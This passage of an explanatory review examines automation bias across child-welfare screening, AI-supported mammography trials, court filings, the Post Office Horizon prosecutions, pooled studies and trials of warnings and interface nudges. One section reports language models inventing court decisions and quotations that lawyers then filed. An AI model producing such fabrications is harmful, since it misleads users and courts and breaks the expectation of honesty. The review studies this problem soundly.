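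Below the highest range of scores, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families correctly given the same scores. This pattern would appear if workers followed the scores, but also if the errors were small.

A call worker has good reason to examine low scores more critically, since she presumably most fears that a child will come to harm after she closes the case. The direction of an error also mattered in Maryland's courts, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When officials there miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh.

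The county's data show no clear sign that workers followed the software more readily for some groups than for others. After the launch, investigations of high-risk cases increased for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. This is a coarse test of selective adherence because it does not separate out the cases with wrong scores.

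The study is good evidence against strong automation bias when scores were too low, at least among experienced workers who have their own information. Automation bias is plausible when scores were too high, but showing it would require knowing how many of the wrongly labelled families the same workers would have investigated without a label.

### Breast screening with AI

Older detection software only marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and laboratory studies suggested that readers sometimes overlooked or dismissed cancers the software had not marked. Newer AI also rates how suspicious the whole examination looks, and a screening programme can use this rating to decide how many radiologists read it. A low rating can then reduce human scrutiny even if each radiologist reads as carefully as before.

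The Swedish MASAI trial used AI in this way. Its final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

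AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the main benefits of AI-assisted mammography were 44% less reading for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. A programme can detect more cancers overall and still miss some that it would otherwise have found, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last round.

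| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, which just excludes the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as the acceptable limit. The higher detection rate is statistically significant (p = 0.031).

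This is strong evidence that the AI did not make screening much worse overall, and it probably improved it. It doesn't show whether radiologists missed particular cancers because of a low score. As in Skitka's simulator, an aid can prevent more errors than it causes and still cause some. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Two radiologists working without AI might have caught some of the 82, even if the AI helped to find a larger number of other cancers.

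Even if researchers identified such cancers, they could not assume that automation bias caused the misses. Only one radiologist, instead of two, read the scans of a woman with a score of 9, so a cancer might have been missed because there was no second reader or because the first reader trusted the score. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the MASAI team is still studying how the AI changes radiologists' reading and which interval cancers they missed.

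Most interval cancers are probably not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (68.9%). If the same share applied in Sweden, a more attentive radiologist could have caught only about 25 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers. Comparing the totals could not reveal a few extra omission errors among those 25.

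Software updates may not reduce this problem much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The update therefore improved the flagging of cancers that radiologists already find, but not of those they miss.

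AuntMinnieEurope describes MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) covers a large British trial that was announced in November 2026 and has no results yet.

### Cancers in images that the AI tagged "normal"

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a German study of 461,818 women that looks more closely at cancers an AI did not flag. The study did not use random assignment, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

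The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, the software's safety net showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists chose between the AI's viewer and their usual one for each examination. The AI group consists of examinations where at least one of the two radiologists used the AI's viewer.

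With AI, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But Eisemann and colleagues also report what happened to the examinations tagged "normal" in each group, and their counts give the following rates.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
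|---|---|---|
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. This difference would be consistent with omission errors if the tag reassured radiologists. In that case, they missed about 16 cancers, still far fewer than the 204 diagnoses from the safety net.

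The other rows make this explanation less likely. If the tag had made radiologists skim the images, they would probably have recalled fewer women, but they recalled slightly more. The groups diverge only at the biopsy. The tag may have reassured the physicians who did the follow-up tests, or fewer of the recalled women may have had cancer.

The second possibility is quite likely, because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI's viewer and then switched to their usual one, which had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss findings with colleagues. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" image may have switched viewers before submitting her report, which would have moved a cancer from the AI group to the control group. The tag was also visible in the worklist, so some radiologists in the control group had seen it too. The difference is also based on only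 45 cancers. By a rough calculation, the AI group's rate could be anywhere from 69% lower than the control group's to about the same.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Images without anything suspicious are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the difference is not clear evidence of reduced vigilance.

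Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias caused by the "normal" tag may be beneficial if it discourages needless recalls. The raw recall rates for tagged examinations do not show this effect. Radiologists were willing to overrule the tag, since they sent 8,032 examinations tagged "normal" to a consensus conference.

Researchers can also study cancers that an AI does not flag by putting every image through both standard reading and an AI-based procedure. A trial of 31,301 women, summarised by cancer.fr, ran standard double reading alongside a procedure in which no radiologist looked at images that the AI rated low-risk. Such a comparison can show which cancers a programme would miss by relying on the AI completely, but not how a low rating affects a radiologist who still looks at the image.

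Omission errors in AI-supported screening are therefore plausible, but neither the Swedish nor the German results demonstrate them. A study that randomly assigned some radiologists to see the "normal" tag and others to read the same kind of image without it would give a much clearer answer.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions or quotations from real ones. Lawyers have repeatedly included these in court filings without checking them, even though they could look up a decision to see whether it exists.

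Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings. According to Vaquill, a legal software company, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) used the same database to estimate 712 cases in late December 2025, so the count roughly tripled in under ten months.

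The count cannot show how often people who use AI fail to check its citations. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written passages that someone did check, and the database covers only cases where a court noticed a problem and wrote about it. The increase may reflect wider use of AI, more suspicious judges or both. Some entries list the AI tool as "implied", meaning that the use of AI is inferred. The database also includes people who represent themselves, and they may not know that language models invent cases or where to look up a case.

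*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. In January, the defendants complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief included made-up quotations and statements of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations. The lawyer also filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

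In the original brief, the lawyer clearly relied on AI output instead of checking it. This is the weak form of automation bias in Jovchevski's terms, because the contrary evidence was easy to find and the lawyer did not consult it. The correction is harder to explain this way, because by then the lawyer knew that the AI had been wrong. Haste or a wish to save the argument seems at least as likely a cause as trust in the software.

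Lawyers can also pass on an AI's errors by trusting each other. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in a Delaware federal case broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. He also failed to verify the citations, but he may have been relying on his colleagues more than on AI.

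Opposing lawyers normally provide a further check, as the defendants did in *Leiske*, but this check is weaker if both sides depend on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

Specialised legal research tools can still give false information, even though they look up real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools did so at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer who has been warned about ordinary chatbots may check these tools' answers less, although the court records cannot show whether this happens.

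Invented citations in legal filings are the best evidence from everyday work that people fail to verify AI output even when verification is easy. Automation bias is clear when a lawyer admits having relied on the AI without checking, and plausible in many of the other cases. The records contain almost no evidence about incomplete suggestions, because a database of fabricated citations won't include a brief whose citations are all genuine, even if the AI left out the most important contrary decision.

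### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, was not AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much money the branch should have. When it wrongly showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

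The case resembles a commission error by an institution. The software indicated that money was missing, and the Post Office believed it over the subpostmasters, who said that no money was missing or that they had not taken it. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

Each accusation may have looked reasonable on its own, since a shortfall in one branch can be a sign of theft. The strongest evidence against the accusations was the number of subpostmasters who reported unexplained shortfalls. An investigator with a single file could easily miss this without comparing their complaints.

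However, trust in computers is only one of several explanations. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A judge who accepted Horizon's figures may have been applying that rule rather than showing automation bias. Defendants also had little chance of producing evidence of a fault, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the system and its technical records.

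The Post Office also had its own reasons to defend Horizon. If the software was unreliable, the organisation's accounts and earlier prosecutions were in doubt. Managers might therefore have dismissed the complaints even if a human bookkeeper had produced the contested figures.

Whether Post Office managers showed automation bias therefore depends on what they knew. The Independent reports that the public inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. A manager who sincerely trusted Horizon and ignored the warnings may have shown automation bias. One who knew about the faults and still vouched for the figures in court did not, because she was asking judges and juries to rely on the software without relying on it herself.

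The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has examined this question, but the first volume of its final report covers compensation and the human impact of the scandal. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the prosecution strategy, the organisation's culture and what senior executives at both companies knew as separate topics. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest, and described even that date as unlikely.

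## Pooled results and the case that following advice is reasonable

Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. From pooled results, they estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

This is a relative increase, so wrong advice would add two or three errors per 100 cases if physicians working alone get 10 wrong, and 13 if they get 50 wrong. Relative increases are also hard to compare or average across tasks, because they depend on how often people err without advice. In Harada's trial, physicians without the AI's list missed 61% of the diagnoses that the list lacked, so even a list that misled everyone could have raised their errors by only 63%. In the life-support simulator, where unaided students rarely erred, being given a wrong diagnosis made errors six times as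 common.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants but did not calculate an average. An average would have meant little because the studies measured different things. Most counted agreement with wrong recommendations, while others counted complete changes of answer or used weight of advice. The review also treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing.

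Findings on automation bias conflict. In a study of 30 physicians reading electrocardiograms, wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Three other studies, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's, found no general deference to AI. Their results fit better with the idea that people follow advice that matches what they already believe.

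Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias. They could easily have missed studies of people who ignore good advice, because those studies often use the term "algorithm aversion" instead. The review is therefore better evidence of what makes over-reliance worse than of how common it is compared with under-reliance.

Professional experience was the most consistent protection, but it may help less with omissions. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists more often accepted ratings that were too high, but omission errors were similar at all levels of experience. In another study in the review, people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than its false alarms.

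An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias occurs even when people have no competing task such as the steering in Skitka's simulator, and that it becomes more likely as the automation gets harder to check.

### When people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked more broadly whether people with AI perform better than either people or AI alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured performance differences in units of standard deviation, which puts different tasks on a common scale.

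People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, had one result of each kind.

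| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69% because people replaced the AI's right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. On balance, they relied on it too little. Some may still have followed wrong advice they could have caught, because overall accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't measure automation bias, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that humans defer to machines too much.

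The averages also combine very different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions but seemed to improve it on creative tasks, though that gain was not statistically significant.

In most of these experiments, participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment had 30 trials and no practice. Results were 0.34 standard deviations better with feedback, but the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) includes zero. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other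 differences between the experiments may explain the result.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The most detailed evidence of under-reliance comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same X-rays in more than one condition, usually at least two weeks apart.

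The researchers scored the estimates against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not improve their average accuracy. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources. It uses odds, so a probability of 75% becomes 3 to 1:

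log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The weight a person gives this evidence is b, and the weight they give their own reading is d. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d, which means giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own reading, and they call the opposite "automation neglect". They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which is automation neglect.

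Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 90%. If she gives that evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises it to only 64%. This weight, b, was 0.25 and 0.53 in two other versions of the model, so the size of the neglect is uncertain, but in all three versions radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

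Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. Giving good evidence too little weight shouldn't cause this, because it only wastes some of the evidence's benefit. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a second mistake: the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks an abnormality is 60% likely. The AI's estimate is 30%, and 10% of patients have the abnormality. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she becomes more confident, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI's estimate is already based on the same shadow and is still only 30%, which is probably a reason for her to become less confident.

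The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the two sources as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction. In those readings, the AI increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it would move her in the right direction and not too far, and there the AI reduced the distance by 9.5 points. In the rest, where she might go too far, the distance grew by 3.2 points. These effects almost cancel out, which explains why the average didn't change.

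This result is compatible with the mammography experiment. Even a radiologist who gives an AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight will sometimes follow it to a wrong answer, which counts as automation bias in an experiment with many planted errors. Agarwal and colleagues used a real AI that was better than most of its users, so neglecting it was the more serious mistake. Radiologists also varied a great deal, and 48% improved with the AI.

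### When following the AI is the better bet

People can make errors by following an AI even when following it is their best available choice. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 720 | 80 |
| Physician wrong | 180 | 20 |

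The physician and the AI disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of them (69%). A physician who knows only these accuracy rates should follow the AI whenever they disagree. She will then be right 900 times instead of 800, although she will be wrong in 31% of the disagreements.

This physician started with the right answer in 80 of the cases where the AI was wrong, and she gave it up every time. The usual measure of automation bias gives her the worst possible score, a 100% rate of negative consultations among right first answers, even though no other policy based on the same information would produce fewer errors.

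The physician's and the AI's errors may not be independent, since a faint fracture is hard for both to see. The next table keeps their accuracy the same and varies how often they are both wrong on the same case.

| Both wrong, per 1,000 cases | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 0% |
| 20 (independent) | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |
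| 80 | 140 | 86% | 9.3% |

When the AI and the physician tend to make the same errors, it is more sensible to follow the AI in a disagreement, because the physician would have avoided fewer of its mistakes. But agreement is also less reassuring, because a physician whose diagnosis the AI confirms may be wrong almost as often as the AI is overall.

The physician usually has information about a case beyond her average accuracy. If she is 97% sure of her answer, and the AI is no more reliable than usual on that case, the AI has only about a 22% chance of being right when they disagree. She should keep her answer whenever her confidence exceeds the AI's accuracy, provided her confidence is a good guide to how often she is right.

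A single decisive fact can outweigh the AI's better record. Suppose an ectopic pregnancy is 90% likely given the AI's suggestion, and the physician sees a negative blood test that the AI did not have. If the test is negative in 1% of women with an ectopic pregnancy and 99% of women without one, the probability falls to about 8%. Following the AI would then be wrong about 92% of the time. If the AI had already used the test, lowering the probability again would count the same evidence twice.

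An AI may also be less accurate than usual in a particular situation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the US Army's Patriot missile system, which fired on two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The operators had followed the system's classification of the threat even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong, which was a reason to trust it less than its record suggested.

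In Skitka's simulator, the gauges were always right and the students knew it. When the aid contradicted a gauge, the aid therefore had to be wrong, however accurate it had been before. No student who had both the gauge reading and the aid's advice in mind could reasonably follow the aid.

A student might still have had a good reason not to look at the gauges if checking them took attention away from steering. The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, so most checks would have found no error. But students with the aid didn't steer any better, so any attention they saved by not checking had no visible benefit. The simulator result is therefore much better evidence of a real mistake than an experiment where the only information against the advice is a participant's own uncertain impression.

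The calculation is different when a list may be incomplete. Suppose an AI's list of diagnoses includes the right one 90% of the time, and the physician's tests detect each listed condition 95% of the time. Starting with the list is sensible, but if every test comes back negative, the patient's condition is more than twice as likely to be off the list as on it. The physician who sent the woman with ovarian torsion home could therefore defend testing for the three listed conditions first, but not stopping after those tests.

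### Whether sensible reliance can be a bias

Jovchevski and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what a bias is. On one view, biases are assumptions that help people choose when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, and they can be useful. A physician who follows the more accurate AI could be biased and still reasonable. On another view, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard, such as the rules of probability. On this view, following the AI in 69–31 disagreements isn't a bias.

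The second view makes many experiments hard to interpret. Hullman and colleagues, as summarised by Berger and colleagues, argue that some studies don't give participants enough information to find the right answer, so even a perfectly rational person would make errors. They conclude that these studies can't justify claims that people are biased in how they take advice from AI.

In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy and recognised that its first 10 suggestions were right could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92%, using Laplace's rule of succession. If she was less accurate than that herself, following the AI on a doubtful image made sense. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

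This objection is much weaker where participants could find the answer. The students in the life-support simulator could see readings that contradicted the aid, and the Greek teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct. In the Lahore trial, the antibodies were strong evidence against the AI's diagnosis, though the physicians did not know the AI's error rate. As the trial's critics noted, a colleague's wrong advice might have misled the physicians too, and relying on a good colleague is often sensible for the same reason.

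Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who follow a system without consulting contrary evidence may be negligent, and that people who know of such evidence and defer anyway fail in their duty to exercise their own judgment when the stakes are high. A favourable error rate doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns how people decide as well as the errors they make. But a physician who examines the contrary evidence, finds it weak and concludes that the AI is probably right has exercised her judgment. Requiring her to prefer her own answer would harm some of her patients.

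### When the AI is rarely wrong

As an AI becomes more accurate, following its advice becomes more reasonable, but its remaining errors become harder to catch. Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves to 99% accuracy, while the physician remains at 80%. They now disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases, and the physician is right in only 8 of them. If she overruled the AI in 20 randomly chosen disagreements, she would typically correct one error and introduce 19.

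To overrule the AI successfully, she needs evidence beyond her first impression. When the AI was right 90% of the time, that evidence had to favour her answer by a little over 2 to 1. Now it has to favour her answer by about 25 to 1. A clear test result may be that strong, but a vague feeling that something is wrong rarely is.

If the physician can't meet that standard, she could simply accept every suggestion. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons.

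In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that physicians who correct a stronger AI may make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases.

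That study compared the AI with physicians working separately. The essay's evidence on physicians reviewing an AI's work comes from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments published before mid-2023, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The 2025 review found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. This is good evidence against assuming that physicians add accuracy by checking the AI's work, but it isn't evidence that they reduce it.

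Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and in one comparison the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Medical Economics also notes that one of the essay's four authors runs an AI healthcare company and another has investments in that company and OpenAI.

The essay suggests two reasons why physicians might make the results worse. Experts are especially inclined to override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Physicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have observed among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. They would then be less able to recognise the few cases in which the AI is wrong.

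But a less accurate physician can still contribute useful information. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different kinds of errors. Berger and colleagues also note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments often outperforms both. The losses in other experiments may therefore come from how people use the AI's answer once they have seen it.

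The radiology experiment supports this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologists' judgments and the AI's predictions would be more accurate than the AI alone. Because the radiologists didn't combine them well, the researchers instead looked for the best way to assign cases based on the AI's prediction. For one type of abnormality, when missing it was harmful enough, the best assignment involved radiologists in 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without seeing the AI's prediction.

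## Trials of ways to reduce automation bias

Radiologists sometimes do better without AI advice, but most organisations that pay for an AI want their staff to see what it suggests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help people reject wrong advice. Many of their trials do not measure whether these methods also lead people to reject correct advice.

### Training, prompts and a second person

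Skitka tested several remedies at once in a second experiment with the flight simulator and its monitoring aid. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. Over four flights, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group the same thing as the second, and also explained commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

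| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong directives they followed by about a third, but they still followed 43%. Skitka reports that this group did significantly better than both of the others. Its advantage over the first group looks sound, but a rough calculation from her standard deviations suggests that chance could explain both the gap of 0.72 between the two groups that had to check and the gap of 0.53 between the first two groups. It is therefore unclear whether an order to verify helps by itself, and how much the explanation adds.

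None of the interventions reduced omission errors. A student who has learned to be careful can check a wrong directive because it appears on the screen, but to catch an unannounced event she has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight while steering. A short briefing may not be enough to create that habit.

The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error. The prompt appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it gave students no reason to check one directive more carefully than another. The co-pilot was supposed to watch the gauges too but had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many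 errors in groups of three as they did alone.

A second person who has no other work and judges each case independently might do better, as a second radiologist does in breast screening. Skitka's experiment didn't test that arrangement. The paper also gives no figures for correct directives, so it's unclear whether the training made students slower or more hesitant when the aid was right.

The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were still susceptible to wrong advice after a 20-hour course. Letting people experience a failure, as in the life-support simulator, may work better than telling them about one.

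### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to give than a course, and is meant to lower people's expectations of the AI so that they check its advice against the evidence more often. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this in three experiments with the tissue-sample task, in which the AI mislabels every sample of one kind and labels the rest correctly.

In the first experiment, 175 students used the AI. Some read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used participants recruited online and a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

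| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that stating the AI's error rate is better than stating its accuracy. The results were in that direction, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. Students who read "80% correct" also didn't think more highly of the AI. They later estimated that it had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who read "20% wrong" and 22% among those who read neither. The AI had actually been wrong 16.7% of the time.

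The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Averaged over both, it reduced errors by about 8 percentage points. The researchers argue that in the third experiment the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the difference between warned and unwarned people, 15% against 24%, was not significant, so the third experiment is only weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

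People who were warned still made far more errors than they would have made without the AI. Most people notice the AI's mistakes on their own, so they learn little from a general warning. In the second experiment, 82% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 93% of those who had read the warning. Warnings also did not significantly change how people later classified evenly mixed samples, where former AI users tend to repeat the AI's bias.

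Warned people did about as well as unwarned people on samples that the AI labelled correctly, but most of these samples were so easy that someone who ignored the AI would have got them right anyway. The third experiment included one harder kind of sample, which people without AI misclassified 13% of the time. Unwarned AI users misclassified 3% of these and warned users 5%, so the warned group kept most of the AI's benefit. A warning might do more harm in a task where the AI is much better than its users.

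Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested warnings on participants who used an AI's dashboard to choose job applicants. Those who had read about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Similarly, demands for accountability did not improve the performance of the pilots in Mosier's simulator. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may do both.

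### Signals that show which advice to doubt

A confidence signal can show people which advice most needs checking. The Lahore team tested such signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, which resembled a warning, and also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation.

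According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings determine the colour of the light. It is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models are 100% confident, and orange in between.

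Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few randomized results in which changing the interface improved physicians' performance with flawed advice. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. But some of it may have come from the other three, where a reassuring colour could have encouraged physicians to accept good advice.

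The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two signals. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case and only the light differs between recommendations.

The benefit may be smaller with an AI's real mistakes. The researchers had planted the errors, so the models were rating claims that ChatGPT had not generated itself. If ChatGPT had actually misdiagnosed myasthenia gravis as ALS, GPT-5.1, one of the three models behind the light, would probably have been more confident in that diagnosis. The other two models are more independent, but different language models often make the same mistakes. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could then be worse than no light, because it gives the physician another reason not to check.

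A stricter way to reduce commission errors is to show no advice when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in medicine and reports that it reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss patients who have the condition. This may be because clinicians treat the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, or because they lose help on difficult cases.

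### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The system may ask for the person's own answer first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. People who have already formed an opinion can compare the advice with it, and a disagreement may make them curious about who is right.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analyzed data from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI named an ingredient to replace and suggested substitutes. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the right ingredient and named a harmless one.

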